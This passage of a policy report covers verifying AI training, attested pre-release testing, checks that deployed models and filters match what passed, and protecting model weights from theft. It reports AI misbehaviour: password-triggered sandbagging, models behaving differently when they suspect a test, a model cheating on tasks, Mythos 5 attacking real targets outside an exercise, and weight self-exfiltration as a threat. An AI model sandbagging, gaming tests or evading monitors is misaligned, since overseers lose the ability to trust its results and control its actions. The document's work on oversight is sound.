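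This compute is harder to measure than to define. A chip generating attempts does nearly the same work as one answering customers, so a classifier that recognises training by its physical signs may label the generation of attempts as ordinary use. Slow outside connections would obstruct conventional training but would still carry the attempts, because they consist of text. Reinforcement learning also weakens one of Shavit's protections against forgery, in which a developer commits to the training data in advance. The model produces the data during training, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the method to this case.

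Generating attempts for reinforcement learning still differs from serving customers in some ways. The chips that generate attempts need updated weights from time to time, whereas a model that serves customers may stay the same for weeks. Taps at the edge of a group of chips would record these weight transfers along with other files. The attempts also have to be sent for grading and training, and a verifier who re-ran a sample of them would find long series of answers to the same few problems. That evidence is in the content of the traffic, so a regulator who wants to count reinforcement learning correctly will need the more intrusive methods, which are also the least developed.

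## Testing before deployment and keeping safeguards switched on

Once a large training run is on the register, regulators will usually want someone to test the finished model for dangerous abilities before its release. Because skipping a test leaves no trace in chip use, the developer has to supply positive proof. What sounds like one requirement involves five separate claims:

1. Someone ran the test.
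2. They ran it on the model in question, not on a weaker or better-behaved one.
3. The model that customers use is the one that passed.
4. The promised safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, are running.
5. The result is a good measure of the risk.

Protected hardware can already give good evidence that a particular test ran on a particular model. It takes more work to link that model to the one customers use and to show that its safeguards are on, and no hardware can show that the test measures the risk.

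Outside testing can depend on the developer's goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with their developers, and Ansari points out that this leaves open how anyone would verify compliance if a developer stopped cooperating. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises a Financial Times story that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

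### Keeping the model and the test secret

An outside evaluator usually sends test questions through the developer's own interface, where the developer can read them. The questions may then end up in training data, by accident or on purpose, and later models will score well because they were trained on the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but they are its most valuable property and may be dangerous if misused.

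Confidential computing lets both parties run the test without revealing their secrets to each other. Each sends its material to a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read it.

An enclave also has to prove what software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these keys, which let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before that layer runs, from the firmware up to the test program. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed list is the attestation.

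A hash means little to someone who does not know which software produced it. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer built from public code in a way that lets any expert rebuild it and get an identical file with the same hash. The lowest layers are closed, so users must still trust the chip's manufacturer. The protection also fails if the manufacturer and the machine's operator work together against a user.

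### An attested test, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol with regulators in mind. With some details from Trask and colleagues added, a test would run like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, so the developer has now committed itself to this model.
2. The developer or the evaluator starts a fresh enclave, which creates a new pair of encryption keys and puts the public one in its attestation.
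3. Each party checks the attestation for itself. It looks at the manufacturer's signature, the software hashes, and a random number that it supplied moments earlier, which shows that the attestation is not an old one.
4. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the evaluator does the same with the secret test.
5. The enclave decrypts both, takes its own hash of the weights, and runs the test in a sandbox, where neither party's code can interfere with the rest of the system.
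6. The enclave releases one overall result, such as a score or a pass, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data.
7. The statement goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down and erases its memory.

If a developer tested a weaker model, the hash in the signed statement would not match the published hash. Anyone could check this without seeing the model's weights or the test questions.

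The code that runs the model may contain trade secrets, which makes it hard for the evaluator to approve. Trask and colleagues let each party hide parts of its code, provided that software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list of basic mathematical operations, which cannot send data anywhere. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, though not exactly what it calculates.

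A signed result can still mislead if the developer chooses which results to publish. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. A developer who submits ten slightly different versions has an 89% chance that at least one will pass, if the versions' results are independent. A public log prevents this only if it records the start of every test as well as the results developers want to show.

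Small tests also leave a wide margin of error. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, and on one of them their protected model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases. The true rate could plausibly lie between 1.4% and 4.2%. A pass mark of 3% would fall inside that range, and the signature would not make the result more precise.

### Pilots and their costs

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first practical trial between two organisations, which AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran in 2024. The trial used an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced AISI's secret tests, so neither side risked anything valuable. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone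 on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

In the trial that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to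 matter most for sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests that governments run.

The 2026 trial showed that two organisations would trust the method with real assets, but a suspicious regulator would want stronger assurance. Google could not rebuild its model-running software entirely from public components, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system. Google owned the model and operated the computer, and its own services signed and verified the attestation that vouched for the enclave. This arrangement protects reasonably well against test questions leaking into training data by accident. It would offer much weaker assurance if the developer were suspected of cheating, and a regulator should then at least insist on using another company's cloud.

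Early enclaves were also expensive. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon enclaves that run on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, and had to compress their 8-billion-parameter Llama model to fit. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on an AI chip, the normal way to run the model. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the normal method, mostly because it lacked AI chips.

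AI chips with built-in protection have since removed most of this slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same machine with protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives figures for two sizes of Llama model.

| Work | Cost of protection | Source |
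|---|---|---|
| Inference, 8-billion-parameter model | Under 7% | *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* |
| Inference, 70-billion-parameter model | Near zero | *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* |
| Inference on Nvidia B200 chips, well configured | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on B200 chips, worst cases | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200 chips | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The highest overheads came from unpatched software and from jobs with long inputs and short outputs. Many multiple-choice tests have long inputs and short outputs, so evaluators may not always get the lowest overheads. That hardly matters for a single test, which uses little compute compared with training. Attestation adds little delay, taking about 1.2 seconds on Nvidia's H200 hardware in *EnclaveX* (2026).

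Model size is a more serious obstacle. Asad and Grunseid measured one machine with eight chips and left out transfers between machines, which the largest models need. Trask and colleagues name enclaves that span many machines as the next step. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids putting the whole model in an enclave. The developer runs the model normally and records hashes of its intermediate results at set points. The verifier later picks a few blocks of the calculation, each covering some of the model's layers, and an enclave repeats only those.

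Current enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that manufacturers have kept costs low partly by giving up protection against them. This is acceptable when a cloud company with no stake in the test runs the machine. But a developer testing a model in its own data centre could open the server, so a regulator should want the test to run somewhere that both sides can guard. Baker and colleagues list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the equipment that still has to be built.

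### Is the deployed model the one that passed?

A developer could pass the test with one model and serve customers another. The most direct protection is to serve customers from enclaves too. Under Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the enclave fetches the signed test result from the public log, loads the developer's weights and stops if their hash does not match the one in the result. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the response, the model and its test result. A regulator could enforce testing by requiring large services to run on hardware that cannot load a model that has not passed.

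Exact hashes are awkward in practice, however, because developers often compress a model after training to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave do the compression and sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one. The statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that the two models behave alike. In their experiment, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, and compression caused part of the gap. Regulators would have to decide which changes require a new test.

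Most AI services do not run in enclaves, but a verifier can check them by re-running a sample of their requests on a trusted copy of the approved model and comparing the outputs. Even an honest developer's outputs will not always match, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. In a busy AI service, the order changes constantly, depending on the type of chip and how many requests are processed together. The differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which token the model picks, and every later token then builds on a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model received the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and produced 80 different outputs.

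Their own method makes use of the way models choose words. For each possible next token *i*, the model calculates a score ℓ*ᵢ*. The software adds random noise *gᵢ*, multiplied by a setting called the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

*zᵢ* = ℓ*ᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*

The noise comes from a starting number, the seed. If the developer and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise, and only rounding should separate their results. The verifier feeds the prompt and the developer's answer into the trusted copy, works out which token it would have picked at each position, and measures how far the developer's token fell short:

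gap = *z*(verifier's token) − *z*(developer's token)

The gap is zero when the tokens match. If the two best candidates had totals of 7.312 and 7.311, a rounding error could easily have swapped them, so the gap of 0.001 is harmless. Rounding would be hard to accept as the explanation if the developer's token had a total of 4.0. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range found in honest runs. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating it, because a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one.

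Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched when the developer was honest. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a model had secretly been compressed to 4 bits per weight. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When honest developers used several types of chip, the range of acceptable gaps widened. For the largest model, the standard version of the test could then no longer reliably detect a small change in temperature.

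These results suggest that substituting a clearly different model would be easy to catch. The experiments did not include a model retrained to drop its refusals, which might answer most ordinary requests in nearly the same words. The minor changes they did test often left more than 95% of tokens matching, so a verifier looking for a narrow alteration would need a large sample and should include requests that the alteration would affect.

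Comparing the model's internal calculations is faster. Karvonen and colleagues had the developer send a fingerprint of these calculations with each token, and could detect 4-bit compression from just two tokens. But the fingerprint shows only that the approved model could have processed the text. A developer could write the text by other means, run it through the approved model afterwards and send a matching fingerprint.

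Mathematical proofs would avoid the need for a trusted copy, but they also have to rely on sampling. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the calculation in a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 chunks. The verifier always checks two of them, plus three picked at random from the other 161, so a single false chunk among the 161 has only a 1.9% chance of being caught. If a developer cheated in the same way every time, about 160 such checks would have a 95% chance of catching it, but cheating once would usually go undetected.

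AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are harder to check. They may call websites or other programs that give a different response the next day. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes recording those responses and feeding them back in during the re-run. For steps whose output still varies, the verifier repeats the step several times and checks whether the median difference between the recorded output and the new ones is below a cut-off. Two honest verifiers can still disagree about a borderline case, and more repetitions do not resolve the disagreement, so choosing the cut-off is a policy decision.

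Re-running also checks only the outputs that the verifier can sample, so the sample has to come from all of the developer's traffic. The network taps and compute accounting used to find unregistered training runs are meant to ensure this.

### Checking that filters and monitors ran

Besides the model's weights, a deployed system includes standing instructions called a system prompt, filters that screen requests and answers, and often a monitor, a second AI that reviews what the first one is doing. A developer could make the system more dangerous by switching off a filter, and the hash of the weights wouldn't change.

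The attestation therefore has to cover the whole system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a service from Microsoft's Azure cloud that comes fairly close. It publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, and users can check that the service matches the list. A regulator could add filters and monitors to such a list, and the enclave's software could refuse to release an answer that had not gone through them.

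Outside enclaves, a verifier can re-run the filter on recorded requests and answers, but how well this works depends heavily on how the records are designed. Suppose a filter would block one request in 1,000, and a developer secretly switches it off for 10% of users. Only one answer in 10,000 would then be one the filter should have blocked. A verifier looking only for forbidden answers would have to check about 30,000 random records for a 95% chance of finding one.

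Now suppose the rules require the filter to attach a score to every request, including harmless ones. If the developer skips the filter for 10% of users, the score will be missing or invented in 10% of the records. The verifier recalculates the score for each sampled record and compares the two, and 29 records are enough for the same 95% chance of detecting this. A developer could still run the filter and ignore the scores, so the verifier should separately sample requests with high scores and confirm that the system refused them.

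Checks that safeguards are switched on have to allow for legitimate exceptions. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testing with safeguards off is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it does not test the safeguards. A regulator may therefore need a second test with them on, and each signed result should identify the whole configuration tested.

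A filter or monitor can also run exactly as promised and miss what matters. UK AISI found signs of this problem in its tests of unreleased models. Monitors read an agent's actions and the text in which it reasons about what to do next. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Records of chip use or network traffic could prove that a monitor read every line but not show whether those lines reflected the agent's real plans.

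### When a genuine result misleads

An enclave can run the right test on the right model and still sign a result that misrepresents the danger. The simplest cause is poor elicitation, where the evaluator fails to bring out what the model can do. A model that completes a task on 10% of its attempts will probably fail on a single attempt, but has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Better prompts and tools can raise its chances further. Attestation helps a little because the signed hash fixes the number of attempts and the tools, so experts with access to the test program can judge whether the test was too easy to pass.

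Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect. A developer could train a model to fail questions about dangerous chemistry unless the prompt contained a password. The hash would match and the enclave would report the score correctly, yet any customer with the password could use the hidden ability. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help, because the model only has to recognise the subject. Schnabl and colleagues mention intentional underperformance as a problem for audits, but their protocol has no defence against it. Checks on training could support testing here, because a verifier with a genuine transcript of the training run might find the examples used to train the model to underperform.

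A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, even if nobody planned this. In AISI's December 2026 report, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure alone does not show that the test results were wrong, because the model may have considered the possibility without acting on it.

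Anthropic has come closer to measuring how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measurement from the company's report on Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge then scored how much the model's belief that it was being tested had shaped a real choice. The score reached the cut-off in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of what the model would have chosen without that belief, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the safety results.

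A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In one version, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment covers one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Under a release rule that allowed cheating in up to 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would have passed only when the prompt included the sentence.

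An incident at AISI shows how hard it is to interpret behaviour when a model suspects a test. In July 2026 the institute asked Mythos 5 to find a piece of protected data in a simulated network, but left it connected to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

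XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. An attested result would not resolve the disagreement, since both sides accept that the tests took place and agree on the scores.

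Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight, because a model might behave well only while it suspects a test. Similarly, a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but one that doesn't may have lacked the right prompt or held back. A signed result showing that a model failed a safety test is therefore strong grounds for stopping its release, much stronger than a signed pass is for allowing it.

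Making a test more secure may make it less realistic. An enclave that protects both sides' secrets has to block almost all outside contact, whereas an agent in ordinary use browses websites and writes to people. A capable model may detect the difference. Opening the enclave to the internet would weaken its protection and risk another incident like AISI's. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on by default in its cyber tests.

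Evaluators can partly work around this by looking inside the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2. Outside evaluators rarely get the access to the weights that such methods need, but an enclave could in principle let them use the methods without taking a copy of the weights. Evaluators could also study records of real use after release, when the model has less reason to suspect a test. That would help with common faults such as cheating on tasks, but it would come too late for a rare, catastrophic ability, which testing before release is meant to find.

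### Models in use before release

A rule that requires a test before public release does not cover how a developer uses the model before then. The developer's staff may use it to write code or run experiments for months, and in that time the model could cause harm by escaping control or sabotaging the developer's work. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows large-scale deployment only after tests show that the risks are manageable. Such a rule would cover internal use if the law defined deployment by the amount of computing rather than by who the users are.

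A regulator could, for instance, allow a developer 100,000 chip-hours to run a model that has not yet passed its tests, or about 140 chips running for a month. Developers would label each stretch of recorded traffic with the hash of the model that produced it. The verifier would re-run samples to check the labels, and would add up the hours. The allowance would have to be large enough for thorough testing, since testing also uses chip-hours.

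Small-scale internal use would remain hard to detect. If one copy of a model needs about 30 chips, a developer could run 30 copies on 900 chips, fewer than the thousands at which Baker and colleagues' methods begin to work. Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because the model's practice attempts would use up any allowance within days. If the law exempted these attempts, a developer could describe useful internal work as training.

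Regulators could instead require tests during training, for example each time total compute doubles. A run that grew from 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then need three more tests after the first. Automated tests in an enclave could keep up with that schedule, but experts who spend weeks trying to draw out a model's abilities could not, unless the developer paused training or observed a waiting period before internal use. Each result would apply only to the weights tested, and the model could gain a dangerous ability before the next test.

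## Physical and digital security of model weights

Tests, filters and monitors restrain a model only while its developer controls it. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, on hardware that regulators don't track. A developer that has promised to withhold a dangerous model must therefore keep others from stealing its weights.

Oversight of compute helps here because the weights of large models are mostly stored in data centres, alongside chips that inspectors may already be counting. Inspectors can examine the building, the machines and the outgoing cables. It is much harder to check whether the staff are trustworthy, and no inspection can establish that nobody has already taken a copy.

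### Why weights are the asset to protect

RAND, a US research organisation, drew on interviews with 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on how developers could prevent theft. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids almost all of that expense. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may partly reveal, and enough chips to run the model, at an estimated 2024 cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

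Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most employees can use the model without reading the file. An engineer can memorize the architecture, however, and much of the training data comes from public sources. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with the research ideas behind a model, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories and can leak in a short conversation. Inspecting data centres would do little to prevent such leaks.

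### RAND's five security levels

RAND listed 38 ways attackers could get a developer's model weights, from bribery to exploiting software flaws, and asked experts how feasible each would be for attackers of different strengths. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
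|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Few storage sites, interfaces that make copying hard, regular staff screening |
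| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, armed guards, nobody working alone |

RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence at higher levels, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

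### Where the leading companies stand

RAND meant the levels as a guide for security teams, so a company's level is a judgement rather than a certification. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which would leave their model weights open to theft by a well-resourced state.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, according to its report *Activating ASL3 Protections*. The controls implement a standard in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic (2023) has revised many times. A revision of 14 May 2025 removed sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers the standard must stop. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of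 SL3.

Critics doubted that Anthropic met even its own standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* infers from the many regions where Amazon offers Claude that the weights are stored in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, where those companies' staff could access them. This complicates inspection whether or not it breaks the commitment, because a regulator who visits only the developer's premises would see only some of the copies.

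Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March, after consulting security staff from AI companies. They plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and redesigned chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. On that schedule, the strongest models would remain exposed to a determined state until at least 2028.

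### What an inspector would see

Security measures differ in how much an outsider can verify and how quickly the results go out of date. The table groups the main measures by how an inspector would check them.

| Measure | What the inspector sees | How long the finding holds |
|---|---|---|
| **At the site** | | |
| Guarded access | Guards, locked doors, visitor logs | Until routines slip; SL3 calls for roughly hourly sweeps for intruders and monthly sweeps for devices |
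| Hardware inventory | Serial numbers that match the list | Until equipment next moves |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Unbroken seals and casings | Covers the time since the last check, but not the time after the visit |
| Limit on outgoing data | The limiting device and every cable out | As long as nobody alters the device or adds another way out |
| **Through the hardware** | | |
| Secure boot | A signed record of the software that started | Until the next restart or update |
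| Encrypted, chip-bound weights | Proof that only approved chips can unlock the file | Until someone changes the list of approved chips or finds a flaw in them |
| **Through people and procedures** | | |
| Staff vetting | Files and interview notes | About six months, RAND's interval for rescreening staff with access to weights |
| Access rights | A list of accounts and a log of approvals | The day of the inspection |
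| Laptops and contractors | A sample of devices, contracts and audit reports | Little longer than the check itself |

Guards and inventories need no new technology. Tamper-proof server casings are less advanced, and Baker and colleagues list them among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves visible damage, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

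That standard works better for checks on training than for protecting weights. An inspector who discovers an unregistered training run a month late can still halt it or forbid the model's use. By the time an inspector finds a broken seal on a server that held weights, a thief may have had them for weeks. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest casings that respond to tampering, for example by erasing the data inside.

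### How long it takes to copy a model

The size of the weights gives defenders an advantage that they lack with most secrets. If every route out of the data centre is slow enough, a thief will need years to extract a whole model:

transfer time = size of the weights ÷ permitted outgoing data rate

A model with one trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A thief might compress the file to half a byte per parameter before sending it, reducing it to 500 gigabytes.

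| Outgoing data rate | Full weights (2 TB) | Compressed copy (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary data-centre link | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 127 kilobytes per second | 6 months | 6½ weeks |
| 5% of the full weights per year, RAND's example for SL4 (3.2 kilobytes per second) | 20 years | 5 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour, RAND's example for a researcher's server at SL3 | 571 years | 143 years |

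Many large models consist of specialised parts, and RAND warns that stealing a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the compressed copy is 125 gigabytes, which a thief could extract in 15 months without exceeding the SL4 limit. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful content is no more than a tenth of the file's size and to set limits accordingly.

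A limit on outgoing data works only if it covers every route out. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so an inspector also has to check how guards search people at the door. For networks that are completely cut off from the outside, RAND proposes a limit of 50 gigabytes a month that counts data carried out on drives and paper as well as data sent over cables. The attacker's methods matter less than for most defences, since a physical limit equally slows a hacker, a corrupt employee and an AI model trying to copy itself.

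The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about whether such limits are practical. At about four bytes per token, 3.2 kilobytes per second allows roughly 800 tokens of text per second, which is enough for a research team but not for a service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by designing for models that a company uses internally. In their draft, the weights stay in a sealed-off part of the network, and any transfer too large for the limit travels on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

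Companies that serve the public have to use looser controls. Anthropic's system monitors outgoing traffic for unusual activity and blocks it when theft seems likely, and the company hopes to tighten the limits over time. An inspector could confirm that this system is running, but would also have to judge whether it could distinguish theft from heavy legitimate use. A fixed limit is easier to verify because the inspector only has to measure the rate of outgoing traffic.

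### Locking weights to approved chips

Encryption protects weights even if someone carries the drive away, provided that the key stays behind. The difficulty is that chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. RAND and Thiergart and colleagues would confine that step to approved chips, roughly as follows:

1. When a chip starts up, secure boot checks the signature on each layer of software and stops if it finds one that nobody has approved.
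2. The chip sends an attestation of its identity and software.
3. The developer's storage system compares the attestation with a list of approved chips and software versions. If they match, it sends the weights in a form that only that chip can unlock.
4. The chip blocks the surrounding computer from its memory, decrypts the weights and runs only approved code.
5. The chip encrypts any protected data again before the surrounding computer regains access. During ordinary use, it releases only the model's answers.

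Confidential computing, already used in tests of models, can also protect weights from theft. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was a strategic next step for protecting weights, although the version for AI chips was not yet ready for production use in mid-2024. For SL5, RAND also proposes sealed devices that can run or fine-tune a model but have no function for releasing its weights, though it knew of no such device in 2024.

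Current chips do not fully protect model weights. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the computer's main processor, when the AI chip should enforce it alone. The chips are also vulnerable to physical attacks, so they need guards and casings to protect them. An attacker might also extract weights by combining several approved operations that are each harmless in isolation. Secure boot would not detect this because every program involved has a valid signature.

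Random sampling works well for finding unregistered training runs but is a poor way to check these protections. A large run occupies thousands of chips, whereas a thief may need only one badly protected server. If one eight-chip server in a fleet of 100,000 chips runs unapproved software, an inspector who examines 1,000 chips at random has only an 8% chance of picking one of the eight. Shavit calculated that 62 inspections would give a 90% chance of finding an illegal training run in a fleet of the same size.

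Attestation can make up for this because it is automatic and takes about a second, so a verifier can check every chip that holds weights. Physical checks are slower, and inspectors can examine every machine only if the developer keeps the weights in a few places. Limiting where weights are stored is already part of RAND's SL3, because each extra copy gives attackers another target.

### Insiders, laptops and contractors

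However well the hardware works, people still have to approve new chips, update the software and move weights between sites. At SL3, RAND would allow 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them under an output limit. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought drastic cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

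An inspector can quickly count the accounts with access to the weights, but the list does not show whether the account holders are loyal. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff vetting, under which only staff with the highest grade could enter protected areas unescorted, and then only in pairs. They describe this as the closest that private companies can come to government security clearance, and leave open whether it would be enough to protect against a state without the government's help.

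Inspectors can at least test whether the procedures work. Anthropic's published plans, for example, make access to weights temporary and require a stated reason and a colleague's approval for each request. An inspector could pick 50 past requests at random and ask for the reason and approval for each. RAND recommends a tougher test, in which an outside team receives an employee's login and tries to reach the weights. A failed attempt shows only that this team could not reach the weights that month, but it is better evidence of security than a written policy.

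Colleagues may notice misconduct that auditors miss. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the checks that governments could introduce soonest. How much these checks would reveal depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible.

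Copies of the weights outside the data centre are the hardest to find, because an inspector who searched the laptops in an office would not find copies on laptops at home. RAND would ban weights from laptops at SL2, but according to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, AI companies sometimes still keep them on researchers' own machines.

Contractors create a similar problem. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor. Using a model through somebody else's account is much less serious than copying its weights. But the incident shows that inspecting a data centre is not enough, because the group could have gained access this way even if the building's guards, seals and cables were all in order.

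### Security conditions in export licences and cloud contracts

A government that controls the supply of chips can make good security a condition of receiving them. The United States has tried this in several forms. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that in October 2024 US export authorities were asking data-centre operators applying to become approved buyers to describe their security, including who could enter the building and how they would monitor their networks.

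More demanding terms followed in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, attached detailed conditions to the approval of data centres abroad. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set them out ("VEU" stands for validated end user, an approved buyer):

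- An accredited outside assessor must attest every year that the data centre meets a federal security standard.
- The server area must have no windows. The site needs either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- The operator must have ways to detect tampering and prevent seizure of the chips, and must report its chip holdings twice a year.
- Weights of the most advanced closed models must sit on machines that no other organisation uses.
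- The operator must limit how much data can leave through every interface to those weights. If a thief could extract the weights in six months or less, the interface may offer only narrow functions, such as answering prompts.
- The operator must vet everyone with unescorted access and run a programme against insider threats.

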